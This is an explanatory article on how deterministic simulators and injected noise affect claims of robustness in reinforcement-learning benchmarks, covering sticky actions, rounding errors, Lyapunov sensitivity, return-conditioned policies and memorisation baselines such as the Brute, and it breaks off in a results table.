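# Determinism and Injected Noise in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: Judging Claims of Robustness

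## Deterministic simulators and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers compare RL methods by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually video games or simulated robots. Most of the classic benchmarks run on deterministic simulators, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is rarely so regular, and a program that scores well in such a simulator can fail after a small disturbance. To test for this, researchers add randomness (injected noise) and then report whether a method is robust. The usefulness of such a report depends on the noise they chose and what they meant by "robust".

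### States, policies and returns

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a simulated robot it includes the position and velocity of every joint. At each time step the learning program, or agent, picks an action, such as a torque for each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and pays out a reward. The rule behind that move is the transition kernel, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, write as

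p(s′ | s, a) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a),

the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. In a deterministic simulator one next state has probability 1 and all others have probability 0.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state and samples one accordingly. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end point such as the loss of the last life in a game. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards. In training, most methods maximise a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Benchmark scores are usually the undiscounted sum, averaged over several episodes.

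Policies can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop policy's actions depend only on the time step, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action from current observations, such as a screen image or joint readings, and so can correct errors. Someone who walks to the kitchen in the dark by counting six steps, turning left and counting four more is following an open-loop policy. With the light on, the same person sees the chair in the hallway and steps around it. If nobody ever moves a chair and every step is exactly the same length, both methods succeed every night, and the number of successful trips doesn't show which one the walker used.

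### Why the standard simulators are deterministic

One of the two classic benchmarks consists of several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers run them through the Arcade Learning Environment, an interface to an emulator of the console. The original console had no source of entropy, meaning no hardware that could supply games with unpredictable numbers.

*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how game programmers got around this. Many games used a linear feedback shift register, a simple procedure that turns one number into the next in a long, random-looking sequence. The first number had to be stored in the game's read-only memory, so the sequence never varied. But the programmers advanced it once per frame, including on the title screen, and human players take an unpredictable amount of time to press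 start, so each playthrough began at a different point in the sequence. Other games got their variety from the player's moves.

A program can start on the same frame every time and repeat a list of button presses exactly. Machado and colleagues note that in almost all the Atari games, the emulator is deterministic given the agent's actions, and every game begins in the same state. Gymnasium, the current standard interface for RL tasks, therefore adds randomness by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation, its v5 games use sticky actions, which means the environment repeats the previously executed action with a fixed probability of 25% instead of taking the new one.

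The other classic benchmark is a set of simulated robots that hop, walk or run, and it is deterministic for a different reason. The robots are simulated in a physics engine called MuJoCo, which describes a body by an equation of motion, dx/dt = f(t, x, u), where x is the state and u the control signal. MuJoCo computes the accelerations and moves the state forward by one short time step. This calculation uses no random numbers, and even the contact forces come from an optimisation problem with a single solution. MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation states that its simulations are deterministic. Documentation for older versions listed one exception, an optional feature that added noise to sensor readings.

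The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that these robot tasks have appeared in hundreds if not thousands of papers. Their designers added randomness only to the starting state. As Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, each episode starts from slightly different positions and velocities, with uniform or normal noise depending on the task. After that, the physics is deterministic.

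### Where randomness still comes from

Start states are the obvious source of variation, and small differences in them can matter. Januszewski and colleagues repeatedly ran trained policies on Humanoid, the most complex of their robot tasks. Returns varied by as much as 11% around the average with three leading methods of the time, but stayed within 1% with their own method, which averages the actions of five networks.

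The policy may also choose its actions at random. If it does not, repeating a run is pointless. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that 100 runs of a greedy policy (one that always takes the action it rates highest) in the deterministic Atari environment give 100 identical trajectories. The average has a standard deviation of zero, which looks very precise, but the 100 runs provide no more information than one. Nagarajan et al. therefore started each of their 100 test episodes from a different state.

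Training adds more randomness. A neural network starts from random weights, tries random actions to explore, and learns from random batches of past experience. A training seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and runs with different seeds produce different policies. To measure each source of randomness separately, Nagarajan and colleagues built a fully repeatable version of deep Q-learning, the algorithm behind the first major results on Atari, and trained it on the game Breakout for 20 million time steps. In each group of five runs, they let only one source vary.

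| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Batches of past experience | 132.84 | 8.89 | 6.69% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.41% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.85% |
| Environment (sticky actions) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.65% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.61% |

With five runs per group and one game, the order of the rows means little. Batch sampling comes out lowest here, but its relative spread is 21.49% when measured on each run's best network instead of its last. The GPU row is the surprising one because its five runs had the same code, the same seeds and a deterministic game, yet their scores still differed.

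The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines the pieces can change from run to run. The error is tiny, but some systems amplify it. If a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ doubles at regular intervals, it reaches about 1 after 53 doublings.

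In 2018 this mainly affected network training. Much of robot simulation has since moved to GPUs as well, so the same effect can now appear inside the environment. *PhysLDM* (2026), a work on simulating soft objects, separates rounding differences from chaotic motion with a test that drops a soft tennis racket to the ground five times from byte-identical inputs. Rigid-body simulation is more reproducible. The *Reproducibility and Determinism* page for Isaac Lab, a widely used robot-learning framework, states that results will be identical on the same hardware and software version, but that they can change on other hardware or when physical parameters are altered while the simulation is running.

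In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven GPU simulators. They simulated a ball rolling down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes, ran 16 parallel copies with identical starting conditions, and compared where the cubes ended up. They found significant variation both between copies within one run and between runs, but for two simulators, ManiSkill and MJX, the measured distance from the outcome of a real experiment had a spread of 0.000 cm. An evaluator who relies on a GPU simulator being deterministic should run it twice and compare the results.

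CPU simulation has a similar but smaller problem. MuJoCo starts each step's solver from the previous step's accelerations. Restoring a saved mid-episode state without those accelerations will make the new trajectory diverge from the old one.

None of this accidental variation can replace a robustness test, because researchers didn't choose its size and can't increase it to find out when the policy fails.

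### Four meanings of "robust"

Every claim of robustness is a comparison between a policy's performance in the nominal environment, the unaltered one in which it trained, and its performance under a perturbation. A perturbation is any departure from the nominal environment at test time. Let J(π, P) be the average return of policy π under transition kernel P. Researchers use "robust" to mean at least four different things.

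- The policy tolerates random noise. Chance disturbs it throughout the episode, for instance with small shoves to a robot's torso, and the measure is J(π, P_σ), where σ is the size of the noise.
- It tolerates changed physical parameters. The robot is heavier or the floor more slippery than in training, and stays so for the whole episode. The measure is J(π, P_ω), where ω stands for the new mass or friction. The physics may remain perfectly deterministic.
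- It withstands an adversary, usually a second optimisation program that looks for the most harmful perturbation within set limits. The measure is the lowest value of J(π, P) over all the kernels P that the limits allow, a collection known as the uncertainty set.
- It copes with new tasks, such as unseen levels of a game. Here the measure is the average return over new environments. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) keeps this apart from robust RL proper, which concerns the worst case.

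A good result in one of these senses does not generally establish any of the others. Random shoves come from all sides and partly cancel out over an episode, whereas a robot that is 20% too heavy is too heavy at every step. An average over new game levels can be high even if the policy fails badly on a few of them. In theory, there is one exception, since a policy with a guaranteed minimum return over an uncertainty set has at least that return under every kernel in the set, including any random ones. In practice, the adversary is a search program that may have missed the worst perturbation, so its result shows only that the true minimum is no higher than the lowest return it found.

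Experiments show that the robustness of a method depends on what is disturbed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five parts that can change: the starting state, the observation, the execution of the policy, the transition and the reward. In published benchmark results and in their own tests of three standard algorithms on small grid worlds, the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, and no method was best throughout. Grid worlds are very simple, but *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) had already found something similar in simulated robots. All the agents it tested had some resistance to disturbed actions, but they were more fragile when observations or dynamics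 were disturbed. The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) builds in this distinction, with separate modules that disturb what the agent observes, what it does and how the environment behaves.

Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to another. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes, in its review of earlier work, that training against adversarial forces has also helped policies cope with changed friction and mass. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a larger comparison, ran 20 algorithms through 220 perturbation settings and found that methods that explicitly model changes in the dynamics were more robust to such changes. This suggests that a close match between training and test helps. Whether one kind of robustness brings another should therefore be tested case by case.

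### The case for deterministic simulators

The main advantage of deterministic simulators is exact repetition. Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, where a repeat with minor differences gives the same qualitative result, from replicability, where an exact repeat gives the same numbers. If a published result does not hold up, replicability lets another group rerun the original experiment and look for the reason, even when the result was a fluke. Exact repetition also helps with debugging, because a robot that falls at step 412 will fall at the same step in every rerun, and the programmer can watch the failure as many times as needed. Repeatability has limits, however, as the same repeatable program produced different learning curves on two machines with different GPUs and software versions.

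Experiments can keep this advantage when noise is added. Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, so an experimenter who fixes the seed gets the same disturbances in every run. Nagarajan and colleagues used the same 100 seeds for every evaluation in their sticky-action group. The whole experiment then repeats exactly, though the policy still faces transitions it cannot predict.

Noise increases the number of episodes needed for evaluation. With a deterministic policy, a deterministic simulator and a fixed start, one episode gives the exact return. When returns vary, the standard error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, reducing the standard error to 1% of the mean takes 400 independent episodes.

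Finally, some tasks really are deterministic. In a software Rubik's Cube, the same turn applied to the same arrangement always gives the same result, so a program searching for a short solution doesn't need to guard against turns going wrong. A memorised sequence of moves is a good answer to a given scramble, and a benchmark that added random turns would measure a different skill.

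## How deterministic transitions hide the effects of perturbations

Determinism is part of the task in a software Rubik's Cube, but in a simulated robot it is a simplification that can give a fragile policy the same score as a robust one. The policy may act badly in states it never reaches, or it may pass close to a failure that never happens. Its training method may also treat every past success as the result of good actions, which is a safe assumption only when nothing is random.

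### States the policy never visits

For a deterministic policy π, the average return is a sum over states,

J(π, P) = Σ d(s) · r(s, π(s)),

where r is the reward and d(s) is the average number of times per episode that the policy visits state s. If d(s) = 0, the policy's action in s has no effect on the score. With deterministic transitions and a single starting state, an episode of 1,000 steps visits at most 1,000 states. The policy could do anything at all in the others and the benchmark result would stay the same.

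Noise changes how often a robot visits each state. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of knocking the robot into an unfamiliar state from which it can't recover. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the robot fails in about 63% of episodes. A second robot with the same score under deterministic transitions might recover every time.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found this kind of brittleness in the standard MuJoCo robots. They replaced the usual neural networks with much simpler policies, some just linear maps from joint readings to torques, which scored about as well as the networks on most of the six tasks. But the benchmarks started every episode from nearly the same posture, and the policies worked well only in the narrow region of states they had visited in training. The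 walker walked very well if it started upright and close to its normal gait, but small perturbations made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn when its heading was changed.

These policies did tolerate some noise. They were trained with random variation in their actions, and leaving that variation on at test time lowered the linear policies' scores by between 1% (swimmer) and 14% (ant). A push is harder to handle because it can take the robot further than the training noise did.

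Rajeswaran and colleagues trained the robots from more varied starting states to make their policies more robust. Some walker episodes began with the robot lying on the ground, and swimmers started facing random directions. The researchers then pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each robot travelled. No policy was trained with pushes, but those trained from varied starts performed best. The physics was still deterministic, so determinism alone does not make a policy brittle. It contributes by keeping the range of visited states narrow, and varied starts can widen that range without adding noise to the transitions.

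### How small errors grow or die out

Whether a small disturbance carries a policy into unfamiliar states depends on what happens to the error over the following steps. Let e be the robot's distance from its usual trajectory, in one dimension. To a first approximation,

e′ = a·e + w,

where e′ is the error one step later, w is fresh random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a is the factor by which the system multiplies an existing error. This factor depends on both the physics and the policy. If the next position is f(x, u) and the policy sets the control signal u = π(x), then

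a = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u) · π′(x).

An open-loop policy does not react to x, so the last term is zero. An uncorrected pole that tips 5% further with every step has a = 1.05. A closed-loop controller that subtracts 0.15 of the error at each step lowers a to 0.9.

In a deterministic simulator that starts exactly on the trajectory, e starts at 0 and w is always 0, so the error stays at 0 whatever the value of a, and both controllers get the same score. With noise, the variances of the separate disturbances add up, and after n steps the error has a standard deviation of σ√((1 − a²ⁿ)/(1 − a²)), or σ√n if a = 1.

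| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.2σ | 2.3σ | 2.3σ |
| 1 | 3.2σ | 7.1σ | 10σ |
| 1.05 | 4.0σ | 36σ | 411σ |

With a = 0.9, the typical error settles near 2.3σ, because the controller removes old error as fast as noise adds new error. With a = 1.05, it reaches about 411σ after 100 steps. If σ is 0.1 mm, these errors are 0.23 mm and 4.1 cm. In practice, the growth eventually stops, for instance because the robot falls over, and the linear formula no longer applies.

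Determinism can therefore do little harm to a benchmark whose policies are stable closed-loop controllers, since small noise would barely change their behaviour. For the unstable controller, the deterministic score is almost useless for predicting performance under noise. Very short test episodes can also hide the difference, since the two errors differ by less than a factor of two after 10 steps.

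### Measured sensitivity of trained controllers

A real robot's state has many dimensions, and researchers describe its sensitivity to small perturbations with the Lyapunov exponent, λ. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ apart are about δ·e^(λt) apart after t steps. In the one-dimensional example, λ = ln a, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9 and 0.049 for a = 1.05. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and the largest eventually determines how fast nearby trajectories separate. The reciprocal of the largest exponent is the Lyapunov time, which *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

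Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the largest Lyapunov exponent for three leading algorithms of the time on deterministic control tasks. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, which learn directly from experience, had negative exponents on the simple tasks, a point mass and a cart with a pole, but positive ones on a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions, had positive exponents on every task. The exponent was 0 in every environment when no controller acted, so the amplification came from the trained policies' interaction with the physics. In one example, changing the starting angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge significantly after 50 steps.

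Motion can diverge without lowering the reward, since two walkers can be out of step while both walk well. In these tests, however, the rewards on the walker and cheetah tasks were also chaotic, and a SAC policy with a good average got far less total reward from some starting states than from others almost identical to them.

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) showed that policies can avoid much of this sensitivity. They trained a policy in the usual way, recorded 128 episodes, and picked the one with the highest return. They then trained the policy further, with a new reward for staying close to that recording. The results for SAC on four of the six tasks were as follows, with rewards out of a possible 1,000.

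| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 975.7 | 974.4 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 758.8 | 735.1 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 919.6 | 939.7 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 282.1 | 345.5 |

Policies with similar deterministic scores can differ in how fast they amplify small errors. In the Walker Walk row, the two policies' rewards are practically equal, but a small error grows by about 7% per step under the first and 0.5% under the second. On the humanoid tasks, errors under the original policies double every three or four steps.

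But a small exponent does not prove that a policy is good. Before fine-tuning, PPO, another standard algorithm, had an exponent of just 0.0117 on Humanoid Walk, but its reward was only 27.6. A robot that has fallen over and stays down is also hard to disturb. Fine-tuning also worked less reliably for PPO, whose exponent on Walker Walk rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526 while its reward fell.

A lower exponent also doesn't guarantee a better score under noise. Young and Pugeault (2024) also trained a version of Dreamer V3 with a penalty on diverging predictions and tested it with Gaussian noise on every observation. It clearly beat the original on four of six tasks. But on Walker Stand, where the exponent had fallen the most (from 0.1688 to 0.0654), the two versions scored about the same. The exponent describes how infinitesimal errors grow, but how much a larger error lowers the score also depends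 on what the robot might run into.

### Safety margins that earn nothing

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a route beside a drop, which has 10 steps and pays 90, or by a detour that pays 80. A fall pays 0, and each step beside the drop fails with probability p. The robot completes the edge route with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so that route is worth

90(1 − p)¹⁰

on average. At p = 0 this is 90 and the edge route wins. At p = 0.5% it is worth 85.6 and still wins, but at 2% it is worth only 73.5. The order flips where (1 − p)¹⁰ = 80/90, which is at p ≈ 1.2%. If the robot had to spend 100 steps beside the drop instead of 10, the order would flip at about 0.12%.

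This problem can arise even if the policy makes the best possible move in every state along the edge. A fall can't be undone, so better recovery skills would not help, and the only remedy is to take the detour. Training in a deterministic simulator favours the edge route however small its advantage. It would do so even if the edge returned 80.01, although a failure rate of one step in 80,000 would cancel the difference. The benchmark also penalises caution, because a method that trained with noise and learned to take the detour would score 80 in the nominal environment and look worse than a method that scored 90.

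The probability p depends on the noise scale σ, the safety margin and the error factor a. If the robot walks 5 cm from the drop with a stable controller (a = 0.9) and Gaussian noise, the error's standard deviation settles at about 2.3σ.

- With σ = 0.5 cm, the chance that the robot is past the edge at a given step is below one in 100,000.
- With σ = 1 cm it is about 1.5%.
- With σ = 2 cm it is about 14%.

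Even a stable controller is safe from small noise only if its margin before failure is several times larger than the error it settles to. Doubling the noise can raise the risk of failure from negligible to decisive.

### Luck that looks like skill

Deterministic benchmarks also hide a weakness in return-conditioned policies, a popular approach to offline RL. In offline RL, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The best-known return-conditioned policy, Decision Transformer (2021), uses the same kind of neural network as language models. In training, it learns to predict each recorded action from the preceding states and actions and the return the episode went on to achieve. At test time, the user asks for a high return, and the policy picks the kind of actions that preceded high returns in the recordings.

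In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that earned a high return once will earn it again from the same start. The Brute, an Atari-playing program, relies on this fact alone. If the environment is random, a high return may have been luck.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a simple example. One action leads to a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and to nothing otherwise, while another always gives 10. On average the gamble is worth 1 and the safe action 10. By Bayes' rule, a return-conditioned policy with unlimited data chooses action a in state s with probability

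π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where g is the return that the user asks for and β is the policy that produced the recordings. Only the gamble ever led to 100. If the user asks for 100, the policy therefore gambles every time, and the 0.01 cancels out of the fraction.

Asking for 10 would solve this particular problem, but in other cases no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two slot machines. The good machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and accounts for 10% of the recorded plays. The bad machine pays 1 with probability 0.1 and accounts for the other 90%. Wins on each machine therefore make up 9% of all plays. However much data it is trained on, a policy asked for a win chooses between the machines at random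 and wins half the time, when it could win 90% of the time by always choosing the good one.

Yang and colleagues ran this example and found the predicted failure. Their method conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future instead of on the return. A training constraint removes information about random rewards and transitions from the summary but allows information about later actions. The method performed close to optimally on the slot machines.

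They also tested both methods on FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The recordings came from a fairly successful policy, with some actions replaced by random ones. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer did about as well as the new method. At 50% it fell behind at every level of slipperiness, and at 70% it had little advantage over plain imitation of the recordings. On simulated robots with noisy actions, the new method generally did better than Decision Transformer, with the clearest gains on harder tasks such as Humanoid. Random outcomes thus hurt return-conditioned policies, but how much depended heavily on data quality.

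Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, argued that most offline benchmarks, including the MuJoCo and Atari tasks, hid this problem because they were deterministic or nearly so. They built three tasks with random outcomes, each with a best possible average score of 1.0, and compared Decision Transformer with CQL, a method that estimates expected returns. CQL scored 1.0 on a gambling task, where Decision Transformer scored −0.02, and led by 0.70 to 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. But Decision Transformer led by 0.80 to 0.61 on Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, so a method that handles luck correctly in principle can still lose for other reasons. A corrected policy that conditioned on the average return of similar episodes did at least as well as both methods on every task.

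Another fix, from *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), replaces the return with an estimate of how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. The basic Decision Transformer still has the flaw, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists among the approach's fundamental limitations.

### How close to deterministic is close enough?

Many simulators have a little randomness, and it would be useful to know when return-conditioned policies can ignore it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, if the user asks for a suitable return, the policy's shortfall from the best possible average return is at most

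ε(1/α + 3)H².

Here ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that a recorded episode achieves the requested return. H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The shortfall is zero when ε = 0.

The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. For ε = 0.1%, α = 10% and H = 1,000, the formula gives 13,000, but no policy could earn more than 1,000, so the result guarantees nothing. It doesn't help with Gaussian noise either, because then practically every step departs from its usual outcome and ε is close to 1. The policy may still perform well in such cases, but the theorem can't rule out failure.

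The slot machine example shows that near-determinism is not sufficient by itself. If the good machine almost always pays and the bad one almost never does, but the good machine becomes rarer in the recordings as quickly as the outcomes approach certainty, the policy still wins only half the time.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, reached a more favourable result for a broader family of algorithms, including ones that collect new data as they learn. They showed that behaviour is near-optimal if the transition kernel is close enough to a deterministic one. The two results are compatible because the slot-machine example changes the recordings along with the noise, while Štrupl and colleagues consider changes in the environment alone. Their analysis covers finite environments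 and ignores errors from limited data. They also showed that at some kernels that are already random, an arbitrarily small change in the environment can change performance abruptly.

### Random shortcuts in mazes

Newer benchmarks add randomness on purpose. *STORI* (2025) modifies Atari games such as Breakout so that experimenters can control the type of randomness. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench* for offline methods that learn to reach goals. They noted that most earlier tasks for such methods were deterministic, and that many of the methods assume determinism and become too optimistic when the environment is random. Their benchmark therefore includes a "teleport" maze with black holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end.

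For a simple moving point, six methods had the following success rates in this maze and in a deterministic maze of the same size.

| Method | What it learns | Deterministic maze | Teleport maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QRL | Distances between states | 86% | 4% |
| HIQL | Intermediate goals | 58% | 18% |
| GCIVL | Values of states | 45% | 45% |
| CRL | Which states tend to follow | 39% | 24% |
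| GCIQL | Values of actions | 34% | 24% |
| GCBC | Imitation of recorded actions | 29% | 25% |

QRL dropped from first place in the deterministic maze to last in the teleport maze, while GCIVL rose from third to first with no change in its success rate. The rankings shifted less with a four-legged robot, but the leader still changed. HIQL's success rate was 91% to CRL's 83% in the deterministic maze, but 42% to CRL's 53% in the teleport maze.

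The two mazes have different layouts, which could explain part of the change. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by using the same maze, with a four-legged robot, and varying the number of active black holes from 0 to 4. They collected new recordings for each version with the same random seed, so that only the dynamics differed. With recordings of long journeys, HIQL's success rate was high without black holes and dropped substantially as their number increased.

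The researchers attribute such failures to overcommitment to lucky trajectories. If a few recorded episodes jump from a black hole to somewhere near the goal, the route looks short. Their method plans a path between landmarks, and before it moves towards a landmark, it checks every place the recordings lead from there. It rejects the step if the goal is out of reach from any of those places. This planner succeeded 91.2% of the time in the standard teleport maze. When the researchers replaced only this check with ordinary estimates of travel time, success fell to 44.3%.

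Randomness can also raise a score. When the recordings contained only short fragments of journeys, HIQL failed even without black holes because it could not learn reliable values for distant goals. With black holes, it succeeded about 33% of the time because they teleported it to the right place by chance.

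## Testing whether a score depends on determinism

A high score in a deterministic simulator can come from a policy that corrects its errors, from a memorised sequence of actions, or from something in between. Four checks help to tell which. In rough order of effort, an evaluator can:

1. repeat one action from one state many times and measure the spread of the next states
2. record the actions of a good episode and replay them from a new start
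3. train a policy that sees only the time step
4. compare the score with that of a simple open-loop controller

The repeat test examines only the simulator. The other three compare open-loop with closed-loop behaviour, and a little theory helps in reading them. Let J_open be the highest average return that any open-loop policy can achieve, and J_closed the highest that any policy can achieve. A closed-loop policy is free to ignore its observations, so

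J_open ≤ J_closed.

If transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, the best open-loop policy scores as high as the best closed-loop policy, because one can record the closed-loop policy's actions and replay them. This is true of every task, even one that seems to need feedback, such as balancing a broomstick on a fingertip. If an open-loop policy scores worse in practice, either the benchmark has some randomness, perhaps only in its start states, or the search failed to find an equally good action sequence.

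### Repeating the same state and action

In *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2023) ran the repeat test on four MuJoCo tasks because their theory applied only to deterministic environments. For each task, they sampled roughly 2,000 states from an agent's trajectories during training, picked 30 random actions for each state, and executed each action 100 times from the same state, which took about 6 million transitions. The spread of the next states, divided by the standard deviation of the states, was 10⁻¹⁶ on two tasks and 10⁻¹⁵ on the other two.

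That is about the size of a rounding error in double precision. The printed formula for the spread averages squared differences, which would make the spread a variance and the typical difference closer to 10⁻⁸. Either way, the difference is far too small to test a policy's robustness within a single step.

Even a rounding error can grow large over a whole episode. Small errors doubled every 3.6 steps under Young and Pugeault's original SAC policy for Humanoid Walk. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach about 1 after 190 steps. The evaluator should therefore repeat some complete episodes as well as single steps.

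The repeat test can go wrong in both directions. A deterministic simulator looks random if the evaluator restores only part of its state. MuJoCo's documentation lists what the next step depends on, which includes the following besides positions, velocities and the previous step's accelerations:

- the internal activation of actuators such as simulated muscles
- stored past controls, if the model has delays
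- any forces the user has applied

If the "sleeping" feature is on, which saves time by skipping objects at rest, a full restore requires copying the simulator's entire data structure.

A random simulator can also look deterministic. If the evaluator resets the random number generator along with the physics, the same "random" noise will return in every repeat. Changing the seed between repeats avoids this, and a trial run with sticky actions switched on will confirm that the test can detect noise. Rare events are harder to detect, since an event with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 repeats. The test will also miss an event confined to one corner of a maze if no sampled state lies there. The sample should include everything the task simulates. According to its documentation, for example, Isaac Lab guarantees identical results for rigid bodies but not for cloth or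 soft bodies.

A spread of zero shows that memorisation could work in this simulator. It provides no evidence that any particular policy has memorised anything.

### Replaying a recorded episode

A replay should start from the original initial state. If the replay does not reproduce the recorded return exactly, the environment has some randomness that the evaluator needs to know about.

A fixed start may not make runs repeatable if the environment does not wait for the agent. Machado and colleagues note that unpredictable communication delays in such environments discourage agents from relying on determinism. *DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) turns the boss fights of *Dark Souls: Remastered* into an RL benchmark. Each fight begins from a saved game, and the environment holds each chosen action for 250 milliseconds while the game runs in real time. If the timing varied slightly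 between runs, the same actions from the same save could lead to different fights, even without added noise. In such a benchmark, the evaluator should replay the action sequence several times from the original start before trying new starts.

The next step is to replay the actions from new starts and run the policy itself from the same starts. The two results together matter more than either one alone.

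| Replayed actions | Policy | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the score | Keeps the score | The task needs little feedback near these starts |
| Lose the score | Keeps the score | The policy corrects errors |
| Lose the score | Loses the score | The policy is brittle, or the new starts are much harder |
| Keep the score | Loses the score | The policy reacts badly to harmless differences |

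The size of the change to the starting state also matters. In the one-dimensional error model from the previous section, an initial error e₀ becomes aⁿ·e₀ after n steps, and during a replay the factor a depends only on the physics. An initial error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps if a = 1.05, but 0.006 mm if a = 0.95. A successful replay after a tiny change may just mean that the episode was too short for the error to grow large.

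The evaluator should also confirm that the starts differ. A common way to vary the start of an Atari game is to have the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues used the Brute, a learning algorithm based on replay, to show how well pure memorisation can do on Atari games. The Brute stores every episode in a tree of histories, where a history h is the full list of actions and observations since the episode began. The root is the empty history, and each branch adds one action and the observation that followed.

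For each action a that the Brute has tried after history h, it stores the estimate

q̂(h, a) = r + max_b q̂(h′, b),

where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the history after the action, and b ranges over the possible next actions. For untried actions the estimate is −∞, and after the end of an episode there is no further reward to add. When an episode ends, the program updates these values from the last step back to the first. In a deterministic game, one try of an action reveals its exact result, so q̂(h, a) is simply the best score still to come that the Brute has ever achieved after taking that action.

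The Brute then follows the best path found so far, with an occasional random action. If the best episode scored 500 and a random action at step 300 leads to a total of 520, the program follows the new path instead. It acts randomly less often at points in the tree it has visited many times, so the search stays close to a promising path. The method never generalises, since two identical screens with different histories are unrelated nodes in the tree.

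Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, the standard deep Q-learning program, and with Sarsa, an older algorithm they combined with hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Each learned for 50 million frames, and its score was the average of the last 100 episodes. They ran DQN 5 times and the others 24 times, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25.

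| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

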